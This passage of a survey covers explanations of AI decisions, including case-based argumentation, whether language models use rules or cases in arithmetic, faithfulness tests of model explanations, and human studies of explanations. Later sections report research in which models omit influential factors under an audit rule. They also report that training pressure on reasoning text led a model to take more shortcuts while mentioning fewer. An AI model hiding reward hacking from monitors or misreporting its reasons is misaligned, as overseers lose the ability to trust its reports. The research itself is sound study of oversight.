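A new case attacks every past case that has a feature the new case lacks, which removes that past case from the debate. The program then accepts and rejects arguments in the same way as ARIA, and predicts the default outcome if it accepts the default argument.

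Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021), in *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)*, illustrate this with a simplified legal system in which the default is "not guilty". In its only past case, a defendant committed homicide and was guilty. If the next defendant killed in self-defense, AA-CBR still predicts guilty, because no case makes an exception. Suppose the court acquits. For later defendants who killed in self-defense, the *dispute tree*, which serves as the explanation, is:

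- Not guilty (default)
  - Attacked by: homicide, guilty
    - Attacked by: homicide in self-defense, not guilty

Nothing attacks the last case, so it defeats the homicide case and the default outcome stands. When AA-CBR itself makes the prediction, the tree is a faithful explanation because the program reached the outcome through these attacks.

Because AA-CBR ignores which side a factor favors, it can discard useful precedents. In *Bribed*, the information was not available elsewhere, so AA-CBR removes *Deceived* and *No Measures*, where it was. Only the default remains, so the predicted winner is whichever side the developer chose as the default. Prakken and Ratsma point out that AA-CBR can even discard a precedent that should force the outcome. If a plaintiff won despite an extra factor for the defendant, a new plaintiff who doesn't face that factor has a stronger case, but AA-CBR treats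 the precedent as irrelevant.

A different problem arises if two cases have the same features but opposite outcomes. Suppose two defendants committed homicide but only one was found guilty, perhaps because the other was a minor and the records left this out. The two cases attack each other, so the program accepts neither. It doesn't accept the default either, so it predicts guilty with no accepted case to support the verdict. Paulino-Passos and Toni's version avoids this by keeping only cases that are "surprising" and "sufficient". Roughly, the program adds a case only if the existing ones would predict the wrong outcome for it and adding it corrects the prediction.

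### Learning which cases are relevant

AA-CBR originally needed people to describe each case with yes-or-no features. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, take the features from a decision tree instead. For example, if the tree tests whether a defendant is 21 or younger and whether they have at most three prior offenses, each test becomes a feature.

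On COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 American defendants, AA-CBR was right 66.3% of the time in predicting who would reoffend within two years, compared with 67.5% for an ordinary decision tree. On simulated welfare claims, the figures were 99.5% and 99.6%. The COMPAS argument graphs had on average 91% fewer nodes than the trees, so they may be easier to read.

The handling of contradictory cases made a much bigger difference. Average accuracy on COMPAS, across different tree sizes, was 49% when AA-CBR kept the contradictions, 57% when the researchers removed the conflicting cases, and 64% when they gave each group of identical cases its most common outcome. With this last method, a case in the dispute tree may stand for many defendants, including some with the opposite outcome. An honest explanation would report how many defendants had each outcome.

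The wording of the learned features also affects which case counts as an exception. A 19-year-old with one prior offense has both features above, and a 19-year-old with ten has only the first, so only the defendant with one prior offense can be an exception to the other. If the second feature were "more than three prior offenses", only the defendant with ten could be the exception, although the facts would be the same.

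Later versions address other weaknesses. *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) lets cases with the same outcome support each other, so that the debate can include cases AA-CBR left out. *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning (with Appendix)* (2024) lets users say which ways of comparing cases matter more. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) applies the approach to images, using a neural component to identify the objects in them. This reduces the work of describing cases by hand, but a dispute tree can be wrong because the network identified the objects incorrectly.

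### Precedents the network never used

When Prakken and Ratsma's method explains a separate classifier, it shows how the output fits the precedents, not how the classifier produced it. They acknowledge that "the explanation can fully deviate from the way the prediction model works."

Suppose Erin's lender finds a past borrower, Ivan, who defaulted with a debt ratio of 0.38 and one missed payment. Erin has a ratio of 0.40 and one missed payment, so she is at least as risky on both measures, and Ivan's case forces a refusal. But the lender's network ignores debts, so the debt ratios played no part in its decision, and training on Ivan's record may not have affected that decision either.

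The lender could still use precedents to check the network. Liu and colleagues prove that a set of precedents is consistent exactly when some classifier could agree with all of them and follow the "at least as strong" principle in every possible case. The lender could therefore have a person review any applicant whom the network refused although a precedent forced approval. The lender wouldn't need to know how the network decides, but the check would catch only conflicts with the recorded cases. If past borrowers like Erin had all defaulted for reasons missing from the records, her refusal would pass the check.

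## Rules and cases in language models

Unlike the lender's network, a language model can write out a reason for its answer. The reason may cite a rule or an example, but the model may have reached the answer in some other way. Such reasons are easier to judge if we know whether language models apply anything like a rule or depend on having seen similar cases in training. Researchers have mostly studied this with arithmetic, where the correct rule is known.

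### Removing neighboring sums

*Case-Based or Rule-Based* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on addition. A model that has learned the rule for addition should get 50 + 50 right even if its training data leave out that sum and all similar ones, while a model that depends on similar cases should fail.

The researchers trained GPT-2 on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, about 10,000 in all. When they picked 70% of the sums at random for training, the model got all the others right. They then removed a square block of 441 sums, in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, and trained the model on everything else. The model had more training sums than before, but within the block it solved only those near the edges. The same failure appeared wherever they placed the block, and in four other kinds of math problem. It disappeared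 when they shrank the block to about half the width, so that every missing sum had a close neighbor in the training data.

The pattern changed when the model learned to write out each column before giving the answer. It could then solve 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, although both were in the removed block. The tens column of 42 + 43 needs 4 + 4, which the model had seen many times in the units column of other sums. The tens column of 47 + 48 needs 4 + 4 plus a carried 1, and no training sum contained that step. The model still depended on cases, but each case was now a single step instead of a whole sum.

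Hu and colleagues got closer to rule-following by putting the rule, a short program for column addition, in the prompt and training the model to quote the relevant line at each step. After training on 100 examples with numbers of up to five digits, GPT-3.5 got more than 95% of 12-digit sums right. Most of the remaining errors were mistakes in executing the right line, such as deleting two digits from a list instead of one.

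Hu and colleagues use "case-based" to mean only that a model's success depends on having similar cases in its training data. They don't claim that it looks up stored sums. A later paper, *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), does conclude that a model with half a billion parameters tended to retrieve memorized examples in math problems. By contrast, *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) found that transformers tended to use rules when generalizing from what they had learned in training, and similarity to examples when generalizing from what was in the prompt.

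### Which documents shape reasoning

Removing a block of sums works when researchers control all the training data. For models trained on huge amounts of text, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated influence instead, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used EK-FAC to rank 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. A factual question might ask for the world's tallest mountain. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or a simple equation.

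The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question to see whether they contained the answer:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the collection found answers to individual steps in documents that ranked below the top 500, so the answers to reasoning questions were not simply missing from the collection.

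The influential documents for reasoning questions often explained a method. For the slope questions, a document showing how to calculate a slope in code or mathematics ranked in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line from two points. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such overlap, and neither did most control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. Similar wording therefore can't explain the whole pattern.

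These documents are source cases because they are training examples, but they contribute a rule. If a student asked where the model got its method for finding a slope, a page explaining the formula would be a better answer than a worked problem with similar numbers.

The 5 million documents are only a sample of the training text, so the most influential documents may lie outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the top documents were clearly relevant. They also left out the data used to fine-tune the models. In a separate check on a fine-tuning dataset, removing highly ranked documents and retraining a model lowered its accuracy more than removing random ones. This supports the scores, but the researchers could not run the same check on the original training text.

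### Many narrow heuristics

A model that learned from explanations of a method may not use that method internally. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models complete problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps. They found that much of the computation comes from neurons that each respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of certain answers. One neuron was active when the result was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range.

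A few such neurons can single out an answer. Suppose a second neuron favors results that end in 8, and a third favors results between 140 and 165. Then all three neurons support 158, while only two support 168 and 178. No neuron has performed the subtraction, and the problem need not have appeared in the model's training data.

In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough to solve most of the problems the researchers tested. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a recognizable pattern. When they disabled all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still solved many of the problems that fit the pattern because other neurons supported the right answer.

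Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a general rule nor a memory of particular cases. It is hard to explain both briefly and faithfully, because a full account would have to list many small patterns and how much each one contributed. "I subtracted 68 from 226" describes the task but not how the model got 158. The findings may not carry over to every model, because the models tested read a number such as 226 as a single token, and a model that reads one digit at a time may work differently. The researchers also chose which kinds of pattern to look for.

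### Arithmetic with written steps

Many current models write out their steps before answering, which gives them another way to apply a rule. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied this in Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. A simple classifier could detect from the model's internal activity whether a column of a sum had a carried 1, but this did not show that the model used the information in the way the rule for addition requires.

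To test whether the model uses the carry, Dalton replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a similar sum that had the opposite carry. If the model used the carry in the usual way, one digit of the answer should have changed by 1. In 64 test pairs, one version of this experiment never produced the expected answer. Another produced it 12.5% of the time with the final model. The carry may be stored in a form these methods could not change, so the failures don't prove that the model doesn't use it.

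The written steps had a clearer effect. When Dalton blocked the final model from using either the step that worked out a carry or the step that added it, the digit in that column changed more often than when Dalton blocked two random steps. Blocking only the step that added the carry made little difference, probably because the model could recover the carry from the step before. Since blocking both steps also disturbed other digits, the lost carry may not account for the whole effect. Dalton concludes that researchers have not settled whether models reason abstractly or rely on memory and heuristics, and that the truth is probably a mix.

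### Whether stated reasons predict behavior

Even if written steps affect an answer, a model's stated reason may be persuasive but unfaithful, as Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Since nobody can directly read the process behind the decision, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* to judge an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps an observer predict how the model will answer related questions.

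Suppose a model says that a patient has heart disease and explains why. The test works as follows:

1. Find a real patient record that differs from the first in one or two features, such as age.
2. Ask an observer to predict the model's answer for the second patient, given only its answer for the first.
3. Ask again, but this time also show the observer the explanation.
4. Compare both predictions with the model's actual answer.

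The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Five language models, including some of the 18, were the observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with gains from 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars.

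The explanations might have helped just by being sensible, without containing any information about the particular model. To check this, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
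| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were consistently better than another model's, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the table shows that another model's explanation produced about 90% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from reasons that another model could give without access to how the first one had decided.

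In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation misled all five observers into making the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Under the stated principle, it would have gone straight both times, so the principle can't have been the whole reason. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

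Chance explains some of the failures, because a model may answer the same question differently on another try. For one Qwen model, an observer who always knew its most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78%, but the gain from its explanations was 36%, so most of the shortfall had another cause.

An explanation can also pass the test without being faithful. For Erin's lender, debts and missed payments often occurred together, so the surrogate matched most of the network's decisions while giving the wrong reason. Mayne and colleagues take their altered questions from real records, where features often occur together, so their test could miss the same kind of mistake.

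If a model supports its answer with a past example, the test can show whether the comparison helps to predict the model's other answers. Finding out whether that example influenced the model during training requires retraining or an influence method instead.

### Checks that discourage honest reports

A more direct check is to ask a model how much each factor mattered, then change the factors and see whether its answer changes. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hiring question. One candidate is a White man who arrives on time, and the other is a Black woman with more experience who arrives five minutes late. The job requires punctuality, and the model picks the man. Identity has an influence of 0 if changing "White man" to "Asian woman" never alters the answer, and the punctuality requirement has an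 influence of 1 if removing it always does.

Each check takes extra queries, so an auditor may be able to check only some factors. Zhang and colleagues prove that concentrating on the factors a model reports as important can reward the model for leaving factors out.

Suppose a factor changes the answer half the time, so its true influence is 0.5. The auditor tests it three times and sets the penalty at the square of the difference between the reported and measured influence. Three tests can't give a measured influence of exactly 0.5, so even an honest report of 0.5 gets an average penalty of 0.08. A report of 0 would get an average penalty of 0.33 if the auditor checked it, but the auditor doesn't check factors reported as 0, so it gets no penalty.

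In a simulation, an agent always chose the report with the best expected score. Under this audit rule, it reported 37% of the factors as 0 even though they mattered. When the auditor kept the total number of checks the same but reserved 10% of them for factors chosen regardless of the report, about 98% of the reports were truthful.

The share to reserve depends on the factors. If a question has two factors like the one above and the auditor can make only one check, the paper's formulas imply that honest reporting does better than reporting 0 for both only if the reserved share exceeds 25%. A 10% share was usually enough in the simulation, but it is not a safe default.

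Five real models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families responded to the same incentives when the researchers showed them the expected reward for each report. They nearly always hid the factors under the first rule and reported them truthfully when the checks did not depend on the report. They were much less likely to adapt when they had only a description of the rule. Current models may not exploit such a rule on their own, then, but training that rewards high scores could teach them to.

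Changing one factor at a time can also give the wrong answer about what mattered. Frank, the earlier applicant with a missed payment, a high debt ratio and a new job, would still be refused if only one of these changed. The audit would give every factor an influence of 0, so it would penalize a model that correctly named the missed payment. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't detect such combinations.

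The evidence on whether models hide sensitive factors is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that, on questions about social bias, models often rated the influence of identity lower than its measured influence. In Mayne and colleagues' test on predicting incomes, changing a person's education made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing race, sex or age did not. The models may have been less able to describe how they used education.

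### Training reasons toward or away from the truth

Training can make stated reasons more faithful. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) taught two models to name the word that had mattered most to their answer. To build the training data, they blanked out each word in a text in turn and recorded which one lowered the model's confidence in its answer the most. They counted an explanation as faithful if blanking out the named word changed the model's answer.

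When the models judged whether short texts were positive or negative, training raised the share of faithful explanations from 12% to 30% for the smaller model and from 14% to 26% for the larger one. Training on one style of explanation also improved other styles, such as rewriting a sentence so that the model would change its answer. Most explanations still failed the test, though some of the failures may have involved texts where, as with Frank's application, no single change would alter the decision.

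Training can also make a model's stated reasons differ from its actual ones. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The run was not part of any released model. Google looked at how often the model took shortcuts, getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

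During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

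In a similar run where the training process could not see the written reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the change, although the evidence comes from only two runs. Someone judging the first model by its written reasoning alone would have thought it was taking fewer shortcuts.

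## What people gain from rule and case explanations

An explanation can name the right rule and source cases and still not help the reader. To find out whether explanations help, researchers give them to some people but not to others, then test whether people can predict the system's decisions, make better decisions with its advice, learn to do the task themselves, or see the decision as fair.

Asking people whether an explanation helped does not establish that it did. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 studies covering many kinds of explanation. Explanations made people feel they understood a system better, but tests of their understanding gave mixed results.

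### Understanding insulin advice

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) directly compares rules and examples. Healthy volunteers imagined having diabetes and decided whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. A fictitious system gave advice based on factors such as exercise, sleep and temperature. One group saw only the advice. The rule group also saw the value at which the advice would change, such as a certain temperature. The example group saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where different advice had proved correct.

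The first experiment had 45 participants in three groups of 15, who saw rule explanations, example explanations or no explanation. After 18 practice decisions, they predicted the system's advice in 30 new situations and picked which of three factors had decided it. The rule group picked the deciding factor more often than the other two groups, but was not significantly better at predicting the advice. The example group did no better than the group that saw no explanation.

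The task left little room for improvement, because people with no explanation already picked the right factor almost 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The short practice may also have put examples at a disadvantage, because people who see examples have to work out where the advice changes, which is already in the rule.

The rule group also rated its own understanding higher than the group without explanations did. But across all participants, these ratings were almost uncorrelated with how well people predicted the advice (correlation −0.007). If a care home asked its nurses whether they understood the robot's alerts, it would learn little about whether they could predict the next one.

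### Following advice that is wrong

In the second experiment, with 45 new participants, the system was wrong a third of the time because some of its thresholds were wrong. For example, it recommended more insulin only above 31 degrees, when the correct threshold was 26. During practice, participants found out after each decision whether they had been right. They then made 30 more decisions with the system's advice.

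The table combines both experiments. "No clear difference" means that chance could easily explain the difference.

| Measure | Rules compared with no explanation | Examples compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the deciding factor | Better | No clear difference |
| Predicting the advice | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Rating of own understanding | Higher | No clear difference |
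| Following the advice, right or wrong | More often | More often |
| Making the correct decision | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The result on whether people followed advice is less certain for rules than for examples, because the rule result depended on excluding one participant who had followed only a third of the advice.

The researchers wrote the rules from the thresholds the system used, so the rules were faithful, but people still followed bad advice. A participant who read that the system changed its advice at 31 degrees could recognize the mistake only by knowing that the right threshold was lower. The examples may have been persuasive because each explanation included a past success, so even wrong advice came with a case in which the same advice had worked.

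Persuasion can also make an explanation look more useful than it is. Suppose a system advises people on which of two options to choose, and it is right two-thirds of the time. Someone who follows 70% of its advice, without being able to tell good advice from bad, will be right about 57% of the time. If an explanation persuades them to follow 85%, they will be right about 62% of the time, although they are no better at spotting mistakes.

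*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations in ordinary language raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain therefore came from people accepting correct advice more often.

Experience with AI may help people to be more selective about when they accept its answers. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. When the two differed and the AI gave a written explanation, people without AI experience switched to its answer 76.7% of the time if it was right and 73.3% if it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%.

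The wording of an explanation can change how often people follow an AI's advice without changing how often they are right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive a language model's explanations were, across 6,400 decisions. People followed the AI more often with neutral or mildly persuasive explanations than with none, but the most persuasive ones had less effect. Accuracy did not change significantly. These three experiments tested the effects of showing people an explanation, and an unfaithful explanation could have the same effects.

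### Loan applications and plates of food

Cau and Spano (2026), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, tested explanations of a real classifier's predictions. They asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications. One group had no help from the AI. Another saw its prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy of 83%. The other four groups also saw one of these explanations:

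- three similar past applications, with the AI's prediction for each;
- a rule that led to the prediction;
- a chart of how much each detail of the application contributed;
- three *counterfactuals*, which were altered versions of the application that would get a different prediction.

After eight practice decisions with feedback, each person made eight more without it. The AI was right about five of these later decisions. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Counterfactuals came closest to a clear improvement but missed the study's threshold for significance, although the paper's summary says they improved accuracy.

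Showing people similar applications had no measurable effect on their accuracy, how often they agreed with the AI or how hard they found the task. The layout does not explain this, since the counterfactuals looked almost the same on screen. The AI's confidence score had a much larger effect. When it was high, the odds that people would agree with the AI more than tripled.

Participants were divided about both rules and similar cases. Twelve people called the rules useful and easy to understand, while 12 said the rules were hard to understand or gave no reasoning. Eleven found the similar applications a quick and easy way to compare, and 11 said the applications lacked detail and were hard to trust.

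The rules had high fidelity, because Cau and Spano required the AI to make the same prediction for at least 95% of the applications a rule covered. The similar applications were less closely connected to the AI, because the researchers chose them by comparing their details without considering how the classifier weighed those details. As with Erin, this method can retrieve a similar-looking applicant whom the classifier treats differently. Better-chosen cases might therefore have helped more.

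*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), which studied forecasts about business processes, also found that rules did not significantly change how often people agreed with the system or how confident they were in their decisions. People found rules reasonably simple and satisfying. They liked counterfactuals less, even though counterfactuals improved their performance more than rules did.

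Examples were more useful in an experiment where people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and explained its answers with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognized.

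People trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they recognized the AI's errors better with the photographs. For example, when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, people could see from the photographs that the meals it had classed as similar were a different food.

In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer instead of giving their own. They trusted and preferred the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that testing whether people can predict an AI's answers may not show which explanation works best when people make decisions. The paper treats the ingredient lists as rule-based explanations, but the lists contained no if-then statements, so the results may not apply to a clause like the care robot's.

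Examples do not always make errors easier to spot. Cau and Spano cite an earlier stock trading study by Cau and colleagues, in which people were more likely to rely too much on a confident but wrong AI when they saw examples than when they saw rules or feature charts. The results may differ because most people can recognize a mismatched meal, but few can tell whether two market situations are alike.

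### Partly wrong explanations

None of these experiments compared a faithful explanation with a less faithful version of it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, but with highlighted regions instead of rules or cases. They showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Highlighting marked the part of each graph that supposedly determined its class. Depending on the group, the highlighting overlapped with the part that actually determined the class by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

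Participants practiced on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the AI's classification of 20 more. They were less accurate when the highlighting had 70% overlap than when it had 100%, but their accuracy was no lower at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some people predicted much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

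This is good evidence that faithfulness can affect understanding, but people may be able to tolerate a different amount of error in rules. Slightly inaccurate highlighting still marks roughly the right place. But if Erin was refused because of a missed payment, a rule that attributes the refusal to her debts doesn't help her find the real cause.

Unfaithful explanations can also make a bad system seem trustworthy. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when shown misleading explanations as when shown truthful ones that revealed the bias.

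### Learning to do the task

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a stricter test for programs that learn rules, based on whether people learn from them. *Weak* machine learning improves its own performance with more data. *Strong* machine learning also expresses what it has learned in a form people can read. *Ultra-strong* machine learning does both and measurably improves people's own performance.

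Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turn this into a simple calculation:

explanatory effect = accuracy on new problems after studying the examples with an explanation − accuracy after studying the examples alone

The result is positive if the explanation helped and negative if it did harm. GenEth is strong in Michie's sense because its clauses are readable. Its Ethical Turing Test did not show whether GenEth is also ultra-strong, because the test did not measure whether people judged new dilemmas better after reading the clauses.

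Ai and colleagues credit Muggleton, Schmid and others with the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning, in 2018. In that study, people classified new examples more accurately after seeing logical rules that an inductive logic programming (ILP) system had learned from the training examples.

Ai and colleagues then looked for rules that made people worse. They used a disguised version of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) called the Island Game, in which players win by taking three territories on the same island or three with the same resource. An ILP program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves:

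- To win in one move, make a move that wins the game.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you two *pairs* and leaves your opponent with none. A pair is two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free. The opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after your opponent's reply you have no pairs but can win in two.

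The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online who had average scores on a first test. All practiced on nine positions and learned which moves were right, but only half saw explanations based on the rules. On a second test, people who had seen explanations did better at winning in two moves, no differently at winning in one, and worse at winning in three. The explanations closely matched the learned rules, so the harm did not come from inaccurate descriptions of those rules.

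Ai and colleagues propose two limits on when a rule can help. One concerns how much a person has to learn. If each clause follows one of *m* templates, has up to *j* conditions and draws on *p* basic concepts, the number of possible rules with *n* clauses is

mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ.

In the game, m = 4, j = 2 and p = 2, so each clause multiplies the possibilities by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two clauses allow 1,024 possibilities and four allow about a million. Written in full, the rule for winning in three has seven clauses, which allow about 34 billion. The researchers estimated from participants' written descriptions of their strategies that people recruited online could manage about two clauses and university students about four.

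A rule also helps only if applying it takes less effort than solving the problem without it. The rule for winning in one move describes what people would try anyway, which is consistent with its lack of benefit.

The evidence for these limits is still thin. The researchers used the same experiment to estimate how many clauses people could manage and to test the idea. The student results were inconclusive, with only nine students in the analysis. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already played well.

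*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could take over explaining learned rules. The task was to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit. An ILP program had learned to choose the test that comes closest to dividing the possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven gives about 0.54.

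Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 practiced without explanations, 62 read explanations written by language models, and 42 read brief explanations written by experts. They then chose tests for new circuits and for two related problems, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The explanations had no significant overall effect on any of the three tasks.

The researchers also looked separately at the 56 people who had done best on their first problem. In this group, the brief expert explanations improved performance on circuits, but the language models' explanations did not. This finding is tentative because the analysis was exploratory and the group was small, but it fits the Island Game results, since the language models' explanations were much wordier than the experts'.

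Language models also predicted poorly which explanations would help. They had rated explanations written by language models above the handwritten ones from earlier experiments, including the Island Game. Some of the explanations they rated highest were wrong because they did not account for the circuit's structure. The researchers used only correct model-written explanations in the experiment, so the comparison with the expert versions tests presentation more than faithfulness.

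### Perceived fairness

People affected by a decision may care less about learning the task than about whether the system treated them fairly. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied this using fictional decisions that were all unfavourable to the person affected. In one, an insurer refuses a driver called Sarah its cheapest rate. It explains the decision by describing Claire, a past customer of similar age and driving habits, who had an accident the following year.

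The researchers compared such *case-based* explanations with three other kinds. One listed how much each factor counted, another gave statistics for people of the same age or gender, and the third, a *sensitivity* explanation, stated what would have to change for a different outcome. None of the three was a rule, although a sensitivity explanation resembles one because it gives thresholds.

In one experiment, 325 people each saw 12 decisions, either all with the same type of explanation or all with none. The type of explanation made little difference to how fair they found the decisions, except in loan decisions, where it affected their ratings of the process and of the factors used.

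In another experiment, 65 people saw four lenders or insurers refuse the same person, each with a different type of explanation. The differences between explanation types were much clearer this time. People rated the process as less fair and the factors as less appropriate with case-based explanations than with sensitivity explanations. For loans, they also thought the applicant deserved the refusal less when the explanation was case-based.

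Erin would probably react like the people in the larger experiment if she applied to one lender, and more like those in the smaller one if she compared several. In either case, a lender could not count on a different explanation to make its decisions seem fair, because Rong and colleagues found no positive effect of explanations on perceived fairness in the studies they reviewed. People who understood a decision also did not necessarily accept it. In the experiments by Binns and colleagues, ratings of understanding correlated at only 0.36 with ratings of whether the person deserved the outcome.

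These results concern only how the explanations were presented. Binns and colleagues invented the explanations and deliberately set aside whether they matched a real model's logic. Participants would presumably have given Claire's case the same ratings whether or not it had influenced the insurer's model.

Interviews with 19 other people suggest why past cases may seem unfair. Some wanted to know how many customers the company had considered, or pointed out that a similar person might have failed for unrelated reasons. Others objected to any judgment based on what someone else had done. One said about a refused loan applicant that "what it should be looking for is ability to pay back the loan".

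## Whether likeness to past cases justifies a decision

A nurse who hears that the robot did what an ethicist once recommended may take this as proof that it acted well. In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) describe the principle behind such explanations, that decision-makers should treat similar cases similarly unless the new one differs significantly.

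The argument is strongest when people trust the earlier verdicts and the match is complete. Suppose competent judges agreed that it was right to notify a nurse in an earlier case, and the new case matches it in every relevant respect. Only a relevant difference between the two cases could justify a different verdict now. Since there is none, a different verdict would be arbitrary.

GenEth relies on this argument when it treats matching cases with opposite verdicts as a contradiction that the ethicist must resolve.

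### Agreement without a theory

People often agree about a case without agreeing about why. The philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin saw this in the 1970s on an American national commission that wrote rules for research on human subjects. Jonsen was a member and Toulmin worked on the staff. The commissioners had very different religious and philosophical views. They usually agreed on whether a particular kind of experiment was acceptable, but they disagreed when they tried to explain why.

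In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Jonsen and Toulmin defended *casuistry*, an old method of moral reasoning. A casuist starts with a case whose verdict nobody doubts and moves on to less clear ones, asking at each step whether the new circumstances change the verdict. On this view, people can be more certain about the clear case than about any theory that might explain it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a similar account of courts, in which judges reach "incompletely theorized agreements". They agree on an outcome, and perhaps on a modest principle, while leaving deeper questions open. For example, two ethicists might both want the robot to notify the nurse of a resident's dangerous refusal, one because harm is bad and the other because the resident would not want the harm if he understood it. But they might disagree about a resident who fully understood the danger, so their agreement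 on the first case doesn't show how to decide the second.

Given a new dilemma in engineering ethics, Bruce McLaren's program SIROCCO predicted which past cases and which principles from the engineers' professional code were relevant, but it did not give a verdict. An engineer could read the cases and principles it listed, but still had to decide whether the past cases were similar enough to follow.

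### The missing principle

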